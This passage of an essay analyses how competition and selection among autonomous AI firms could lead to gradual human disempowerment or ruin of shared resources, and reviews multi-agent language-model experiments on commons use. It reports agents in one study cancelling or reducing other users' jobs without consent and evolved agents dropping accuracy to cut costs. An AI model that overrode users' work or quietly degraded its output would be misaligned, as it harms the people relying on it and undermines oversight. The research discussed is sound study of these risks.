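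| Foresight | Restraint, if firms can make binding agreements | No effect, unless firms value people or fear penalties | What firms aim for and how far ahead they plan |

### Dependence on people

Businesses today need people as customers and workers, and they need courts to enforce their contracts. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that this need for people has kept economies, states and cultures serving human interests. They warned of "gradual disempowerment", in which machines replace people in one role after another because the machines are more competitive. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and those that resist the change lose out to the rest. If AI firms could survive by trading with one another, they would resemble the parasite with a second host.

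Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had described such an economy in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In this story, software that automates management spreads because companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. Countries with strict rules loosen them or decline in importance. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines do not, eventually run out.

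Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, banks keep up with the automated companies instead of falling behind. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce drives the outcome, whichever company takes each step. Shutting down one dangerous company would therefore leave room for another.

Critics of this story ask why the companies would stop working for their owners. If a fully automated company did what its shareholders wanted, it could compete as hard as its rivals and still protect the shareholders' air and food. On this view, the problem is AI that does not follow its owners' wishes. One reply is that owners may tell their AI to act faster than they can supervise because rival owners are doing the same, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

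The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how much protecting people slows growth. Suppose that careless and careful firms start out equally common, and that careless firms increase by 50% a year and careful ones by 49%. Careless firms will then outnumber careful ones ten to one after about 340 years. If careful firms increase by only 40% a year, it takes about 33 years. Restraint that barely slows growth can therefore last a long time, but careless firms could still ruin the air or the farmland while they were only half of the total.

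*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, against Kulveit and colleagues, that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand the danger better as it developed, and they could use powerful AI to help address it. This is a good reason to expect better solutions later. But the extra time helps only if people keep the power to act on what they learn, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are losing that power.

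### Thresholds and delays

A gradual change may also give little warning. Like the yeast cultures with many cheaters, an economy could look healthy while losing its ability to recover from a shock, such as a bad harvest or a power failure.

Delays make this worse when firms multiply quickly. Suppose a water supply can support 1,000 firms, the number of firms doubles every year, and shortages appear three years after the firms pass the limit. By the time any firm notices a problem, there are 8,000. If the damage falls on farmland instead, people face the same delay, and even after the delay ends, the firms have no losses to slow them.

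Evolutionary suicide among the firms would usually also require an abrupt threshold, as in the biological models. If the water declined gradually, some firms would go bankrupt, the remaining firms would use less, and a smaller population might persist, which would be a component tragedy.

AI firms that share expensive suppliers might face an Allee effect, in which each firm's survival depends on there being enough others. Suppose a chip factory costs 1,000 a year to run and each firm can pay at most 1. If competition over water reduces the number of firms below 1,000, the factory closes, and the remaining firms fail as their chips wear out. Real firms might avoid this if they could build smaller factories or stockpile chips.

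### One planet

Selection among groups cannot protect the planet as a whole, because there is only one. Restrained viruses and cooperative bacteria won in some experiments by spreading from their own groups to new sites. If AI firms ruined Earth's atmosphere, there would be no restrained firms on another Earth to replace them.

Selection between groups could matter for local resources such as rivers, because a region whose firms protected its river might outlast one whose firms did not. However, an AI firm could open a copy of itself in another region as soon as it could rent computers there. This would resemble the unrestricted migration that favoured rapacious viruses in the experiment by Kerr and colleagues. Restraint would be more likely if regions could exclude firms from elsewhere.

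Competition among countries could also favour weak rules, if weak rules speed up growth and the fastest-growing countries attract the most firms. It would favour protective rules only if the damage from weak rules reduced a country's own growth soon enough.

Firms confined to one planet cannot escape the damage they do. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the opposite case, in which colonists spread from star to star and can always move on. Nobody in this model can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

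Suppose each colony launches 1,000 "seeds" towards new stars and ten survive the journey. A variant that flies faster and loses more seeds, so that only five survive, still multiplies and arrives first. Selection at the frontier keeps favouring speed until only one seed per colony survives on average. The colonists have then given up all their potential growth to travel faster. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

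*Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists settle over short distances and so pass through many generations. If they travelled much farther each time, there would be fewer generations and less opportunity for selection. This objection has less force for AI firms, which might produce many generations in a year. Another objection is that colonists could race as hard as their rivals while planning to use whatever they won for better purposes later. They would keep their aims, but the resources they burned while racing would still be lost.

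Earth differs from Hanson's frontier because its land, mines and power stations already have owners, although its atmosphere does not. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate, and that coordination in biology is only local. The frontier model therefore applies best to resources that firms can take first and nobody can defend.

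### Copies and rival lineages

Copies of one AI firm could be as similar as the cells of a clone, and members of a clone do not compete at all in the tug-of-war model. But each group in that model produces its own output, whereas rival lineages of firms on one planet would draw on the same resources.

Suppose 60 of the 100 firms at the lake belong to one lineage. If one of them decides not to expand, it gives up 10 and prevents 20 of damage. Its lineage would have borne 12 of that damage, so the lineage gains 2 overall. Firms that cared about their lineage's total success would therefore hold back. In a lineage of only ten firms, holding back would spare the lineage just 2 of damage, less than the 10 given up, so firms with the same aim would expand.

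The large lineage still falls behind its rivals. Its 60 firms gain an average of 0.03 each, while the 40 rivals gain 0.2 each and give up nothing. If firms use their earnings to found copies, the rivals' share of the population grows. A common aim can lead a dominant lineage to protect the lake, but selection between lineages works against that restraint. Restraint would be safest if one lineage owned everything, although that would not protect the farmland.

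Identical copies may not share an aim. Two firms that run the same model for different owners could be rivals, and retraining could make copies diverge.

Similarity can also cause failures. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent chose which service to request. In two of the models tested, groups used available capacity better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. Agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, so the difference came from the shared number making them choose alike. Related firms might all crowd into one resource and leave another unused.

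### Enforcement and foresight

Unlike yeast, AI firms could sign contracts, monitor each other and pay fines. At the lake, each firm would gain from an agreement that stopped all of them from expanding. But each firm would also gain by leaving enforcement to others, unless enforcement took few resources or benefited the enforcer directly.

Private ownership could solve the problem at the lake if each firm owned a section and bore the damage to it, but it might not protect the farmland. AI firms that earned more from land than farmers did could buy it, as speculators did in the Balinese subak of Betuas. Rising food prices would make farming more profitable again, but only if people could still afford the food.

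AI firms would have no reason to police each other for harm that fell only on people, so people would have to do it. Pea plants can police bacteria because they control the carbon the bacteria need. People would have similar power over AI firms if they controlled the firms' electricity, chips or bank accounts.

Such power can weaken as partners become harder to replace, as it did when pea plants had mostly poor strains. A government that relied on AI firms for most of its tax revenue might also hesitate to punish them. Control over what the firms need would therefore matter most while people still had other partners.

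Unlike natural selection, an AI firm might anticipate a collapse, but it could still gain by taking more. A firm that predicts a water shortage may protect a shared lake if it can reach an agreement with the other firms, or it may hurry to use the water before they do. For farmland, foresight helps only if firms value the people who need the land or expect a penalty, because a firm with neither motive could predict a famine and have no reason to prevent it.

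### How AI agents treat a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the first widely used test of whether AI agents can show such restraint. The agents are language models. In the fishing version, five of them share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

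Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents can catch all that remains in the third. The other two versions use the same arithmetic. In one, agents decide how many sheep to graze on a common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and production pollutes the river beside them.

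Most of the 2024 models never sustained a resource for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four established agents, the figure fell to 33%. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current AI.

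Later experiments varied how scarce the resource was. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of separate electricity users that could draw on a common reserve. Each agent had to keep its own service running and could not communicate, but it could store energy privately and reduce some of its demand.

Groups from all three model families preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% higher, they overdrew it and later got worse service. At 20%, the reserve fell below its most productive size within five to seven rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round 95% as much as service now. The failure therefore looked more like impatience than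 an unavoidable result of self-interest, at least with only four users.

Binding rules help more when there is enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery proposed laws as computer code and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted without anyone starving in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could no longer feed all five, this happened in only 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them.

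Agents facing scarcity often proposed laws that would remove a member, but across all the standard runs, only 1.6% of proposals that named a victim passed. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised success under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to redistribute the reserve instead of removing anyone. This fits the biological cases in which a safeguard had to exist before the crisis. AI firms would probably reach an agreement more easily while they could all still expand elsewhere.

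*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines what happens when AI agents serve different people. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted jobs done overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents using the same model achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not.

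Larger teams often failed because many members did nothing. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Agents using some models also cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it.

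Paliskara and colleagues improved the results by adding a leader. A leader told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not teams of sixteen. Independent AI firms, however, might not accept a leader. The experiment shows that copies of one model can coordinate badly when they work for different people. It is weaker evidence for a tragedy of the commons, because much of the loss came from inactivity and unfinished work, and the budget was not a renewable resource that overuse could destroy.

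### Agents under selection

These experiments test whether agents can restrain themselves, but the evolutionary argument also involves selection, which they leave out. An agent that takes more does not produce more copies of itself. Suppose one agent in a GovSim lake takes 14 tons a month and the other four take nine each, for a total of 50 tons, which the fishery survives. If the agents produced copies in proportion to their catch, the greedy type would rise from 20% of the population to 28% in one generation. A group that sustains the fishery without selection could therefore deplete it once selection is added.

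Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer by letting successful strategies spread. They asked three language models to write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. In one game, players harvested a renewable resource, and one round of heavy harvesting by everyone would destroy it.

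After 2,000 generations, players in groups of four achieved 91% of the best possible result in this game, while players in groups of 64 achieved 15%. Public-spirited users made up 56% of the population when groups were small and 19% when they were large. Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection, since a small group is more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited players. The tug-of-war model also predicts that unrelated individuals will waste more in larger groups.

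A population of AI firms sharing one atmosphere would be more like the group of 64, or a much larger one. But every new game in the simulation began with a full resource, so players who ruined one could start again with another. The experiment shows selection spreading selfish strategies, but it cannot show a population destroying itself. Users also chose which strategies to copy, and the agents did not reproduce on their own.

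Selection can also damage something agents aren't paid to protect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents arithmetic problems and replaced those that went bankrupt with altered copies of the most profitable ones. The agents ran the same model and differed only in their written instructions. They had no information about how they earned money or the possibility of bankruptcy.

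In one market, agents received a fixed payment for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for every word or word fragment they generated. Selection favoured short answers, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. Accuracy did not fall when Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version without selection, so random changes to the agents' instructions alone did not cause the decline in the first market.

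Accuracy was like the farmland in the example, because the agents that sacrificed it lost nothing themselves. Accuracy fell because working through a problem takes more words, so selection for low cost also removed the work that made answers correct. AI firms could likewise harm people unintentionally if the cheapest way to produce something also polluted the air. A penalty can reverse the direction of selection, as it did in the market that fined wrong answers, but the researchers there could detect every error and no agent could avoid the fine.
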